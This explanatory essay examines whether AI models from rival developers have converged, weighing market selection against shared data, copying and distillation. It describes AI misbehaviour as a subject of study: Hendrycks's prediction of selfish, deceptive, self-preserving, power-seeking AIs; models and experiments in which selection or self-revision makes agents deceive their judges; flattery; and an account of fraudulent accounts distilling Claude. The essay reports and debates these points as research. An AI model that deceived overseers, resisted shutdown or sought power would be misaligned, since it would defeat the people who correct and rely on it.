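# Whether AI models from different developers have converged, and what caused it

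## How AI models get their traits, and what convergence means

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States, and DeepSeek and Moonshot in China, all train large AI models and compete for many of the same users. They keep much of their work secret from one another. Their models nonetheless can solve many of the same problems, answer in a similar tone, come with similar tools for long tasks, and make some of the same mistakes. People disagree about whether the market caused this. Some attribute the similarities to selection, in which buyers and investors reward certain traits until every surviving model has them. Critics answer that products can become similar for many reasons, and that similarity alone is poor evidence of what the market rewards.

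The dispute depends partly on how developers (the organisations that train AI models) work, because a model can acquire a trait at several stages and different people make the decisions at each one.

### How developers make a model

Pretraining comes first and takes the most computing. Developers gather an enormous amount of text, largely from the internet, filter out duplicates and unwanted material, and train a neural network to predict what comes next in a document. A neural network is a very large set of adjustable numerical connections, and training adjusts them to improve its predictions. The result is called a base model. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains why learning to predict text teaches a model so much. A model that can continue a worked solution to 347 × 28 must have learned something about multiplication, and one that can continue an argument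 on a web forum must have learned something about the people arguing. A base model can therefore write in many voices but has no settled voice of its own.

The people who choose a model's training text determine much of what it will know and many of the errors it will repeat. Most leading developers disclose little about how they choose. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, publishes nearly everything about its models, so outsiders can see who decided what. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a pretraining mix of about 6 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The team added a new collection of scientific papers, but most of the mix came from the same types of source that other open projects use. The team then trained the model on a further 100 billion tokens with extra mathematics and code, deliberately including instructions and examples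 of step-by-step reasoning. So even a base model is not a raw sample of the internet. For the larger Olmo 3 model, this whole phase took about 47 days and everything afterwards took about nine.

That remainder is post-training, which turns the base model into an assistant or an agent. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on prompts with example answers and learns to imitate the answers. Whoever writes the answers therefore strongly influences how the model will sound. In earlier projects, human labellers wrote them. For the version of Olmo 3 that reasons at length before it answers, Ettinger and colleagues assembled about 2.3 million examples, and most of the answers came from two Chinese models, Alibaba's QwQ-32B and DeepSeek's R1. The team removed answers that mentioned other developers, presumably so that Olmo would not identify itself as another developer's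 model. They also screened the reasoning for Chinese political values, so they evidently expected Olmo to pick up more than skills from the examples.

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. It is inexpensive. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a leading one, though the method needs an existing teacher and so cannot directly push the best models further. Much distillation happens inside a single company. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic calls this legitimate and says that leading developers routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models, but it objects to rivals distilling its model, Claude, without permission. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from DeepSeek, describes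 a more elaborate use, in which the company trains separate expert models for fields such as mathematics and coding, then uses them as teachers for one combined model.

A student model can also pick up traits that nobody meant to teach it. In the standard demonstration, first reported by Cloud and colleagues in 2025, researchers give a teacher model a quirk, for example by instructing it to love cats, then train a student on the teacher's answers to unrelated queries. The student can still end up with the quirk. This "subliminal" transfer is most consistent when teacher and student derive from the same model, according to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), although it can occur between different models if the queries range widely enough. Rival developers mostly start from different base models, so the strongest form of the effect should be less common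 between them than within one company.

The next stage is preference optimisation, which raises the probability of answers that people, or other models, prefer. In the older version, people rank several answers to the same prompt, a separate "reward model" learns to predict their rankings, and the main model trains to score well with it. Direct preference optimisation skips the reward model and trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The developer chooses the judges, whose tastes shape the model. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, lists the narrow range of people who do the ranking as one of the method's limitations. The reasoning version of Olmo 3 was trained at this stage without human judges. Ettinger and colleagues took the preferred answer from a large model in Alibaba's Qwen 3 family and the rejected one from a very small model in that family, so Olmo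 in effect learned to prefer whatever distinguishes the large model's answers from the small one's. Training on this contrast improved Olmo, although further imitation of the large model's answers had made it worse.

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks scores a model's answers by a rule rather than by preference. The model attempts a problem, a program checks whether the final answer is right or the code passes its tests, and training makes successful attempts more probable. The developer picks the problems and writes the checks but has much less control over how the model reaches the answer, so training can reinforce tricks that satisfy the check along with real skill. For open conversation, which has no such rule, the Olmo team used another language model to grade responses.

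The same training process can make models more alike in content while making them differ more in style. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) followed Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, an earlier project from the same institute, through post-training. Differences in how the models open, close and lay out an answer became pronounced during supervised fine-tuning, and several widened afterwards. Meanwhile, the answers became closer in overall meaning. On a scale where zero means the same meaning, the distance between models fell from 0.252 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.172 after preference optimisation and 0.164 after reinforcement learning. Because both projects come from one institute, these results are weak evidence about models from competing developers.

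People usually use a model through a product. ChatGPT, for example, is the product OpenAI built around the model GPT-5, with a chat window, web access and other software. Product teams add filters for harmful material and write standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. They may also add "scaffolding", software that lets a model plan, use tools and keep notes over a long task. All of these can change what users see without further training.

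### One trait, followed through the stages

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) is a rare account of a developer finding the origin of a trait. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, the word "goblin" became 175% more frequent in ChatGPT's answers. Investigators later noticed that the word appeared disproportionately in answers to users who had selected the "Nerdy" personality, which gave the model a standing instruction to use playful language. Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of the uses of "goblin".

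The instructions explained only part of this. OpenAI had used a reward to encourage the Nerdy style during reinforcement learning. In 76.2% of the datasets the company audited, this reward unintentionally scored answers with goblins or gremlins higher than answers without them. As creature words became more common under the Nerdy setting, they rose by nearly the same proportion without it. OpenAI attributes this spread to answers from one round of training being used as examples for supervised fine-tuning in the next, and it found many mentions of goblins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training, so OpenAI gave Codex, its coding product, a standing instruction to avoid mentioning the creatures.

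So the trait entered through a reward, spread through training, probably returned through fine-tuning data, and was curbed in the product. A user who saw GPT-5.5 mention a goblin could not have learned this history from the answer. OpenAI needed its own training records to trace it, and outsiders who compare rival models rarely have such records.

### Four classes of trait

Goblins are a trivial example. The traits that matter in this dispute fall into four classes, and models may be similar in one class but quite different in another.

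A capability is something a model can do. In 2025, Google's Gemini Deep Think and an unreleased OpenAI model both solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A persona is the stable manner and apparent character in which a model answers, such as the systematic, methodical and analytical persona that *Same Voice, Different Lab* (Krishna, Chadalavada and Jo, 2026) found across nine models. An agent feature is a capacity or interface that lets a model act over many steps, such as the coding environments Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI.

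A failure mode is a recurring way of going wrong. In one example from Marks and colleagues, models sometimes talk as if they had bodies. OpenAI's o3 claimed to have run code on its own MacBook, and a Claude model managing a vending-machine business told a customer it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blazer and tie. Marks and colleagues think this behavior comes from the human characters in the pretraining text. If they are right, two competitors share this failure even though neither copied it from the other.

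The classes overlap at the edges. Flattery, for instance, belongs to a model's manner and is also a way of failing its user.

### Similarity, convergence and equal scores

Similarity is how alike models are at one date. Convergence is an increase in similarity over time, for a specific trait and a specific set of models. Researchers often use "converge" for both, which causes confusion. Krishna and colleagues write that the nine models they studied converge on one type of character, but they compared the models only in early 2026. The models may be very similar, but the comparison can't show whether their predecessors were less so.

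To establish convergence, researchers need the same measurement for at least two dates. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) compared 68 models from 12 providers, released between March 2023 and July 2026, and found that different providers' answers to open-ended prompts had become more similar in meaning. Qiu and colleagues measured 25 features of the answers given by five families of open-weight models (models that anyone can download), using one release from each family in each year from 2024 to 2026. The distance between families shrank by 10% by a broad measure of meaning, but their ways of closing an answer grew 169% further apart on the measure used. Because the same models can converge on one trait and diverge on another, a claim of convergence needs to specify the trait.

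Convergence means that models from different developers have become more alike, not that any one model has become repetitive. A model can give nearly the same answer every time and still differ sharply from its competitors.

Equal scores on benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models, also don't show that two models make the same errors. If two models each score 80% on a test of 100 questions, they may miss the same 20 questions, or they may have no errors in common, so that on any given question at least one of them is right.

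Counting how often the models agree helps less than one might expect, since accurate models agree often by luck. If the errors of the two models are independent, both will be right on about 64 questions and both wrong on about 4, which makes 68 matches without any connection between them. A measure called error consistency, from earlier work by Geirhos and colleagues, corrects for this:

error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

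In the example, the expected agreement is 0.68. The measure is 1 if both models get the same 20 questions wrong, 0 if they share 4 of their errors, and −0.25 if they share none.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, object that error consistency still treats two different wrong answers as agreement. Their measure compares the probabilities that two models assign to each possible answer, with a similar correction for chance. If two models miss the same 20 questions on a four-option test but always pick different wrong options, with full confidence, error consistency is still 1, but similarity on Goel and colleagues' measure drops to about 0.42. Wrong answers that match across models more often than chance would predict are called correlated errors, and a table of scores cannot show them.

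### The explanations on offer

According to the market-selection view, shared traits are common because models or developers that have them gain users, revenue or investment at others' expense. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) applies similar evolutionary reasoning to competition among corporations and militaries. A second view is that developers make similar models because they use the same data, suppliers, methods and benchmarks, distil one another's models, and deliberately copy features of rival products. A third is that the training data and the task leave few good answers, so developers would end up with similar models even without competing or copying. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) supports this possibility with evidence that sameness is already latent in base models. More than one of these explanations may be true, and Krishna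 and colleagues call the likeness they found "overdetermined".

How much convergence needs explaining is also in doubt. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that much of the measured similarity between open-ended answers arises simply because the models are answering the same prompt, though some similarity remained under a stricter comparison. In EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?*, Maria Brbic and colleagues at the Swiss university argue that different models' internal representations of information had also looked more alike than they were, partly because of problems in how researchers calculated the similarity scores.

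## The view that market selection makes models alike

The best-known statement of the selection view is a 2023 paper by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and its conclusion goes well beyond similarity between models. He argues that the most influential AI agents of the future will probably be selfish, meaning that they will spread at people's expense, and that humanity could lose control of its future as a result. In his account, ordinary competition between companies and between armed forces is enough to create this danger, without a malicious programmer or a single machine that escapes from a laboratory. The argument is therefore relevant to the models that rival developers sell now, although he wrote mainly about later, more capable ones.

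### From Lewontin's conditions to selfish machines

In 1970 the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions that many kinds of population can meet, including populations without genes. Individuals must differ (variation), later individuals must resemble earlier ones (heredity, which Hendrycks calls retention), and some variants must spread faster than others (differential fitness). Hendrycks finds all three in languages, car designs and web browsers. Google's Chrome won users with features such as tabs and pop-up blocking, while Internet Explorer got a reputation for being slow and insecure and lost users. Microsoft released the last version of Explorer in 2022 and now builds its Edge browser on the same underlying technology as Chrome.

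He thinks AI models meet the conditions easily. They vary because customers want different things, and because several different models together can be more accurate than one. New models retain traits of earlier ones whenever developers copy or adjust an old model, train a new one on its outputs, or merely reuse an architecture or dataset that worked well. Fitness differs because people adopt, copy and imitate some models more than others.

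These conditions are easy to meet. By this standard, distillation between competitors counts as heredity, and so does copying a feature from a rival's product. Proof that developers copy each other would therefore not refute Hendrycks, because he thinks copying is one of the ways successful traits spread. In an appendix, he gives a stricter formulation from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, which requires that a trait be linked to success partly because it causes that success. If every popular model overused bullet points but people chose those models for their coding, the bullet points would not meet this requirement, because they would not have contributed to the models' success.

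Hendrycks suggests that some traits might evolve independently in different AIs, as eyes, teeth and camouflage did in separate branches of life. One is usefulness, since people adopt products that help them. Another is the mere appearance of usefulness. Developers train models on human judgements, so a model can sometimes score better by confirming a judge's mistakes than by correcting them. He also expects self-preservation, which need not involve any wish to survive. A system that a company relies on for its daily operations is more likely to stay in use than one it can easily shut down. Finally, he expects power-seeking, because an agent with more money and influence can achieve more for its owner.

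Hendrycks argues that competition will push companies towards AI with unpleasant traits as well as useful ones. In his account, companies give AI more work because it is cheaper and faster than staff, and managers drop the checks when months pass without a mistake. They replace detailed instructions with open-ended ones, such as a request for a new marketing campaign based on past successes, and eventually let the AI use bank accounts and hire and fire people. A company that refuses falls behind. Competition also loosens the constraints on AI behaviour, because an agent that will never break the law has fewer options than one that merely avoids getting caught, and so will generally do worse. Hendrycks also describes a hypothetical war in which commanders see a 10% chance of losing control if they give their AIs more autonomy, and certain defeat if they hold back while the enemy does not.

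Animals also cooperate, but Hendrycks doubts that AIs would do the same with people. Animals mostly help relatives or partners who can return the favour. People are not related to AIs and would have little to offer far more capable ones.

His historical evidence is a single long trend toward less transparent systems. IBM's chess program Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Deep learning replaced such programs because it performed better, although even its builders do not fully understand the systems it produces. This shows that developers will give up transparency for performance, but not that they will tolerate deception, which can make the product worse for the customer.

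His definition of selfishness also makes part of the prediction too easy to satisfy. An AI that automates a job and leaves a worker unemployed counts as selfish, even without any intent. A good deal of ordinary automation therefore already fits the prediction, but it is weak evidence about whether models will lie.

### What he would expect of rival models

Hendrycks predicts that models will become more autonomous and more deceptive, which they could do while keeping distinct personas and specialities. He counts specialisation among the reasons to expect continued variety. If every developer's models instead became equally honest, cautious and willing to wait for permission, they would be extremely similar, but his prediction would be wrong.

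He gave no forecast for 2026, but his reasoning implies several predictions. Successive models from every major developer should have taken on longer tasks with less supervision, and a developer that held back should have lost customers or given in. Flattery and other ways of seeming useful should be common and hard to get rid of, at least if users reward them. Models should cheat most where customers check least. Companies should find it harder and harder to remove AI products. Traits that don't affect anyone's choice of model, like a fondness for goblins, should still vary from one developer's models to another's.

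Growing autonomy is weak evidence for market selection, because developers openly pursue it and almost any theory would predict it. Unwanted traits that help sales would be better evidence, and a link between such traits and competition would be better still. In lecture slides on the paper, Hendrycks says that the intensity of evolution depends on the amount of competition and variation. The traits he worries about should therefore spread faster in crowded markets than in markets where one developer has no serious rival, a pattern that shared training data alone would not produce.

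### An older argument from economics

Economists had a milder version of the selection argument long before anyone applied it to AI. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, pointed out that managers who face an uncertain future cannot know which decision will maximise profit. Profitable firms still survive and loss-making ones disappear, whatever the reasons for their decisions. In his example, thousands of travellers leave Chicago and pick their roads at random, but only one road has petrol stations. Soon the only travellers still moving are on that road, and an observer might think they had chosen it with foresight.

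This gives economists some justification for an implausible assumption. Blume and Easley (2007) observe in *Market Competition and Selection* that most economic models depend on extreme rationality, with firms that maximise profit in full knowledge of their technology and prices. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Behavioral Economic Theory*, Manne and Zywicki (2014) interpret Alchian as showing that real firms cannot do this, but that economists can model them as if they did, because markets "adopt" the firms that fit. Milton Friedman argued in a 1953 essay, *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, that firms that did not act roughly like profit-maximisers would lose resources to those that did, so economists could assume maximisation without believing that managers calculate how to achieve it.

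The argument might apply to AI as follows. A developer gives its model a warm manner because its founders like warmth. If customers like it too, developers with warm models will prosper, and the industry will look as though every developer had studied customers and reached the same conclusion. The argument implies that common traits should be profitable, but it implies nothing about selfishness or deception.

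Alchian himself gave two reasons for caution. Survivors need only beat their actual competitors, so a trait can become standard even if it is far from the best. Luck can also be mistaken for merit. He borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which a million pairs of Parisians toss coins once a second, eight hours a day, and each pair stops when the players draw level. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing, purely by luck.

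Later critics, including the economist Sidney Winter, added that selection works only if firms keep the habits that made them profitable, and if profitable firms grow. The first condition fits AI developers poorly when they change their training methods from one model to the next. There are also few AI developers, and the change Alchian predicted in the make-up of a whole population of firms works best when many firms enter and many fail. If the same few developers release model after model, most of the change must come from decisions inside those companies, as staff watch what sells and deliberately adjust.

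### Cowen's demand for a model

In *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, a post on the blog Marginal Revolution, the economist Tyler Cowen asked why Hendrycks's paper reached such an extreme conclusion without formally modeling people's choices. He noted that evolutionary biology and economics are full of models, and he named two assumptions he wanted to see in one about AI. The first is that people will spread the AIs that please them, at least in the early days, and most people do not look for ruthlessness in an assistant. The second is that people can set terms for AIs much as an employer does for staff, and can stop investing in systems that shirk, an arrangement economists call a principal-agent contract. Cowen did not claim to know what result such a model would give, but he objected that Hendrycks had put the probability of doom above 80% without presenting one.

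*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) supplies part of what Cowen asked for. Harris models AIs that design their own successors while people decide how much computing power each line of descendants receives. This allocation defines an AI's fitness, so the model includes human choice. Biological mutations are small and random, but an AI could design a successor quite unlike itself. Harris therefore represents the possible designs as an endlessly branching tree on which no line returns to an earlier point.

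Fitness does not have to rise in this model, because a line of AIs could design worse and worse successors. But Harris shows that the population concentrates at the highest fitness it can reach if fitness has an upper limit and every AI has at least some minimum chance of producing a line of descendants just like itself.

Selection can favour deception when AIs can fool the people who judge them. If an AI's fitness is its real capability plus whatever it gains by deception, an honest AI with a capability of 8 scores 8, while an equally capable one that gains 2 by deception scores 10. People then give the deceptive line more computing power, so selection raises capability and deception together, even though everyone in charge wants only capability. Harris suggests allocating computing power by objective tests instead of human judgement. The result depends on the assumption that deception raises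 fitness, which is much of what the two sides dispute. Harris also leaves out contracts and uses a single fitness function to represent all the people who choose, so we can't tell from the model whether rival developers would end up with similar AIs.

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with populations of 20 agents in simulated markets. The agents all ran on one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their standing instructions. In each of 25 rounds, every agent earned 100 units of currency for answering an arithmetic problem with five-digit numbers. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In the other, there was no penalty for wrong answers, but each token of output cost one unit. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with a new one whose instructions were an altered copy of a profitable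 agent's. They never told the agents how the payments worked.

The average agent initially lost a little over 200 units a round in both markets, but the two populations then changed in opposite directions. Where errors were expensive, accuracy rose from 37% to 94% and average output from 312 tokens to 443. Where tokens were expensive, output fell from 309 tokens to 160 and accuracy from 37% to 10%. One surviving instruction read "Silence is mandatory". Agents that wrote less also got more sums wrong, so selection for short answers increased errors. In a third population, where the researchers removed agents at random, accuracy rose to 67%. That rise could be chance, but it suggests that rewriting the instructions may have caused part of the improvement in the market where errors were expensive.

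Selection also left fewer surviving lineages. When agents were removed at random, about seven of the 20 original agents still had descendants at the end. In the token market the average was 1.3, and in eight of the ten runs every survivor descended from a single founder. Selection can evidently make agents more alike, but predicting what they will be like requires knowing what buyers pay for and which other traits come with it. Pilgrim and colleagues expect some pressure towards short answers in real markets, where tokens usually cost money. However, the buyers in their token market never minded wrong answers, and few paying customers would accept them so readily.

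*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) came closer to Hendrycks's worry. Its agents bid against each other for contracts and rewrote their own instructions as they went. Across 50 scenarios and six models, the agents became more deceptive, even where honest bidding remained viable. But as Pilgrim and colleagues point out, each agent was revising its own strategy. That is closer to learning than to natural selection, in which some members of a population replace others.

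### Domestication as the better comparison

The fullest reply to Hendrycks is *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), by the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich. They accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but object that dog breeding meets them too.

Lewontin's conditions are a minimum, and processes that satisfy them can be more or less Darwinian. Boudry and Friederich take this idea from Godfrey-Smith, who compares evolving populations along several dimensions, including how faithfully individuals copy themselves, how smoothly fitness changes with small alterations, and how far success depends on an individual's own features rather than on chance. The clearest cases have plenty of small variations, accurate copying and gradual change. Empires are a marginal case because a successful empire grows at its neighbours' expense but has no clear offspring. Most computer viruses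 are also marginal because they copy themselves without mutating.

Boudry and Friederich also think AI development is far from the clearest cases of natural selection. Engineers make large, deliberate changes, sometimes starting from scratch, because they have some idea of what will work. Features also pass between companies, as well as from one model to its successor. Biologists call transfer between lineages horizontal transmission. It is common among bacteria, but the more of it there is, the more the lines of descent mix and the less natural selection can explain. So Boudry and Friederich see the copying that Hendrycks counts as heredity as a reason to doubt that his theory explains much about AI development.

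They consider it most important that intelligent people do the selecting. Biologists usually call a population domesticated if humans control its reproduction, and by that test AI models are thoroughly domesticated. GPT-5 exists because people decided to build and release it, not because GPT-4 reproduced by competing with other models in the wild.

Blind selection typically produces selfishness, but selection in general does not. Wild animals that look after themselves tend to leave more offspring, while dogs that attack people tend to leave fewer, because humans kill them or stop them from breeding. Although dogs vary, inherit traits and reproduce at very unequal rates, people have bred many of them to be meek and obedient. Boudry and Friederich therefore accuse Hendrycks of switching definitions. They say he uses a broad definition of natural selection, which includes breeding, to show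 that AIs will undergo it, then draws a conclusion that holds only for blind selection.

Breeding does not guarantee safety, because the result depends on what the breeders want. People bred some dogs to fight, and an army that selects for lethal weapons will get them. But few breeders want a machine that disobeys them. In *The Selfish Machine*, a popular version of the paper, Boudry (2025) extends this point to hostile states, which might want killer robots but not ones that kill their makers.

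Even if AI developers select traits as breeders do, competition could still dictate their choices. Boudry and Friederich respond with the history of aviation and nuclear energy. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers care about safety, regulators demand it and companies suffer for their failures. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed poor security at Pan Am, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Some critics of nuclear energy predicted that competition would erode its safety, but standards rose. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI is harder to regulate, because it has so many uses and engineers understand its inner workings so poorly. But plant and animal breeders knew nothing of DNA for most of their history. Their ignorance led to accidents, such as potato varieties that turned out to be poisonous, but it did not make their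 selection blind.

An intelligent AI might work out what its breeders are looking for and hide its real aims. Boudry and Friederich agree that a selfish agent would do so, but they reply that anyone who tells this story has assumed the selfishness that natural selection was meant to explain. For selection to be the cause, selfishness would have to build up over many generations of models without provoking developers to select against it. They know of no compelling reason to expect that. (They set aside a separate argument, that self-preservation helps with almost any goal and so could arise without selection at all.)

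Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks on one point. Farm animals sometimes escape, choose their own mates and go feral. If AIs similarly began to copy themselves without supervision and competed for resources over many generations, Boudry and Friederich would expect some of them to seek dominance and resist shutdown. They deny only that competition between companies amounts to this kind of selection.

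### What a defender can answer

Hendrycks anticipated part of the reply. In his appendix he calls the distinction between natural and artificial selection unproductive, because the people who do the selecting are under competitive pressure themselves. A developer who chooses to make a model more scrupulous but less competitive falls behind one who does not. Over time, the developers who remain are those whose choices suit the market. Boudry and Friederich's example of aviation is good evidence against the claim that competition always erodes safety, but it is consistent with Hendrycks's point. Passengers and regulators rewarded safe airlines, and the airlines that survived were safe. If passengers had cared only about price, aviation would not have supported Boudry and Friederich's argument.

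Plane crashes are also hard to miss, whereas deception works only while nobody notices it. Boudry and Friederich quote Darwin's remark that "Man can act only on external and visible characters", which supports their opponents' case, because breeders can remove only the faults they find. OpenAI's staff removed the reward behind the word "goblin" after they noticed it. A habit of sounding more certain than the evidence allows would be much harder to spot.

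Deception also does not have to begin with a selfish motive. Hendrycks defines selfishness by its effects, and in Harris's model deceptive lines prosper even though Harris attributes no intentions to them. The process can start with a model that happens to flatter its users and wins their approval for it. This answers the objection that the argument is circular for flattery and false confidence. It is much less convincing for a drive to dominate, which gives the customer nothing and which a developer would have strong reasons to remove.

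The most prominent restatement of 2026 is *Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, published in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. It separates "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments. The researchers warn that AI capable of Darwinian evolution may soon emerge. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research in Hungary, which announced the work, such systems could pass on acquired traits and improve themselves by design, without waiting for useful mutations. TechRadar's *Experts warn 'evolving AI is like an invasive species'* reports the argument that imperfect control over AI reproduction will favour systems that can escape it, much as antibiotics favoured resistant bacteria.

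In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry answers that breeder scenarios are what he and Friederich call domestication. He argues that the cutting-edge development methods described by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also count as domestication, because people still define the benchmarks and control reproduction at each stage. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry note that Boudry accepts the threat from uncontrolled evolution but thinks they overstate how close it is. They respond with the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty is no excuse for postponing affordable protection against serious harm. This principle is a reason to act early, but it isn't evidence that the danger is near. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (2026), Rana and Singh find the breeder and ecosystem categories useful but want measurable thresholds, so that regulators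 can tell when a system has become evolvable enough to need controls.

When developers decide which commercial models to train and release, they select models much as breeders select animals. The most defensible selection view of these models is therefore narrower than Hendrycks's original one. Developers control which models have successors, but customers limit which models developers can afford to build, and customers' choices can also spread traits that nobody asked for. Rival models should then converge on whatever buyers notice and will pay for, along with its side effects. Deception could be one of those side effects if it helps a model win approval and neither buyers nor developers can reliably detect it.

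## The view that developers share inputs and copy one another

Rival developers train their models on much of the same text, hire the same contractors, read the same papers and sometimes train on answers from each other's models. A habit that enters several models in this way will be common whether or not anyone would pay for it. On this view, competition for customers may determine which developers prosper, but the similarities between their models come mostly from shared inputs and copying.

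Court cases, contracts and research papers document most of these channels, but they rarely show how much of a model's behaviour came through any one channel.

### The same text and the same contractors

Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation, has copied billions of web pages since 2008 and gives the archive away. A filtered version of that archive made up 60% of the training mix for OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020. The largest developers no longer publish such figures, but lawsuits and licensing deals have revealed some of the overlap. In two copyright rulings of June 2025, American judges recorded that Anthropic and Meta had downloaded books from Library Genesis, a pirate library. Anthropic settled its case for $1.5 billion, covering roughly 500,000 works, according to *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Google and OpenAI pay the discussion site Reddit for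 its users' posts, and Reddit has sued Anthropic for allegedly taking them without paying.

If a widely copied web page gives the wrong date for a battle, several models may repeat the error even if their developers had no contact. But each company filters and weights its text differently, so two models can start from the same archive and still learn different things from it.

Developers also buy example answers and rankings from outside firms, and competitors have often used the same ones. In June 2025 Meta agreed to pay about $14 billion for 49% of Scale AI, one of the largest suppliers. Reuters then reported that Google, Scale's biggest customer, planned to stop using it, and that OpenAI had already been reducing its work with Scale. If the same workers write and rank answers for several developers, their idea of a good answer could influence several models. But each customer gives the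 workers its own guidelines, which are usually confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the workers' own taste still affects their answers and rankings.

### Methods, staff and tests

Developers who adopt a published training method can also adopt its flaws. In 2024 DeepSeek described an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation, which other developers soon adopted. The model answers the same question several times, and training strengthens the answers that score above the group's average and weakens those that score below it. A year later, in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Zichen Liu and colleagues reported a flaw in the formula. It divides the penalty for a wrong answer by the answer's length, so training discourages each word of a long wrong answer less than each word of a short one. Wrong answers therefore tend to get longer as training continues. Any developer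 who used the original formula risked the same bias, whatever its customers wanted. Publication also makes such flaws easier to correct, so they may not last long.

Researchers also take methods with them when they change employers. In 2017 researchers from OpenAI and Google's DeepMind published an influential paper on training systems with human preferences. Two of the researchers, Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, later helped found Anthropic. A third, Jan Leike, moved from DeepMind to OpenAI and then, in 2024, to Anthropic. In July 2025 Meta made Shengjia Zhao, who had helped create ChatGPT at OpenAI, chief scientist of its new superintelligence laboratory. Employees are not allowed to take secret code or data with them, but they do take their judgement about which experiments are worth running. This is probably an important way for methods to spread, but also the hardest to document, because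 that judgement leaves no record.

Common benchmarks give every developer the same target, although they transfer no text or method. On some popular rankings, people see two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, and a developer can tune a model to win those votes. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Shivalika Singh and colleagues found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on one such ranking before it released Llama 4. If several companies do this, each will tend to keep whatever style voters like. Developers also compare their models directly with one another's. The Chinese journalist 李 reports in *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (2026) that when Moonshot's Kimi K3 reached the top of a web programming ranking in July 2026, Elon Musk compared xAI's forthcoming Grok 4.6 with it. Benchmarks are hard to assign to one side of the debate, because voters on a public ranking resemble customers,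 and similarity that arises this way is close to what the selection view predicts.

### Chatbot text on the web

Since 2022 people have posted a great deal of chatbot-written text on the web, and developers train later models on it. In a 2025 article in *Science Advances*, Dmitry Kobak and colleagues examined more than 15 million biomedical abstracts for words that had suddenly become more common, such as "delves", and estimated that researchers had used language models on at least 13.5% of the abstracts published in 2024. Developers value scientific papers as training text, so some of the words that one developer's chatbot overuses will reach competitors' models through these papers.

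In material published with its 2025 *Nature* article on its reasoning model R1, DeepSeek said some of the web pages it used for pretraining contained many answers from OpenAI's models. Its base model might therefore have learned from those models indirectly. DeepSeek said it had not added OpenAI's outputs on purpose.

When a model identifies itself as another developer's model, it is hard to tell whether the cause is copying or shared training data. In December 2024, users noticed that DeepSeek's V3 sometimes introduced itself as ChatGPT. DeepSeek may have trained V3 on answers collected from ChatGPT, or the training data may have included many ChatGPT conversations from public websites. In either case, the mistake came from another developer's model and did not help DeepSeek's sales.

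### How distillation transfers traits

Developers can also deliberately collect a competitor's outputs and train their own model on them, which is called distillation. The new model learns how the competitor's model opens, arranges and qualifies an answer, as well as the solution, unless somebody edits the examples first.

How much a student model can learn depends on its access to the teacher. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body, counts distillation as authorised when it happens inside one company or under a permissive open-source licence. In those cases the student may learn from the teacher's internal activations, or from the probabilities it assigned to every possible next word, as well as from its text. A competitor who pays for access to Claude or ChatGPT usually gets only the text. That text can still serve as examples to imitate,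 as grades for the student's own answers, or as new problems for reinforcement learning.

### Anthropic's account

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using Claude in this way. It counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and it said the companies had gained access through resellers.

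MiniMax accounted for most of the traffic, with over 13 million exchanges aimed at coding and agents' use of tools. Moonshot had over 3.4 million, covering those skills plus data analysis, computer vision and agents that operate a computer. In a later phase, it allegedly tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. DeepSeek had over 150,000, or about 1% of the total.

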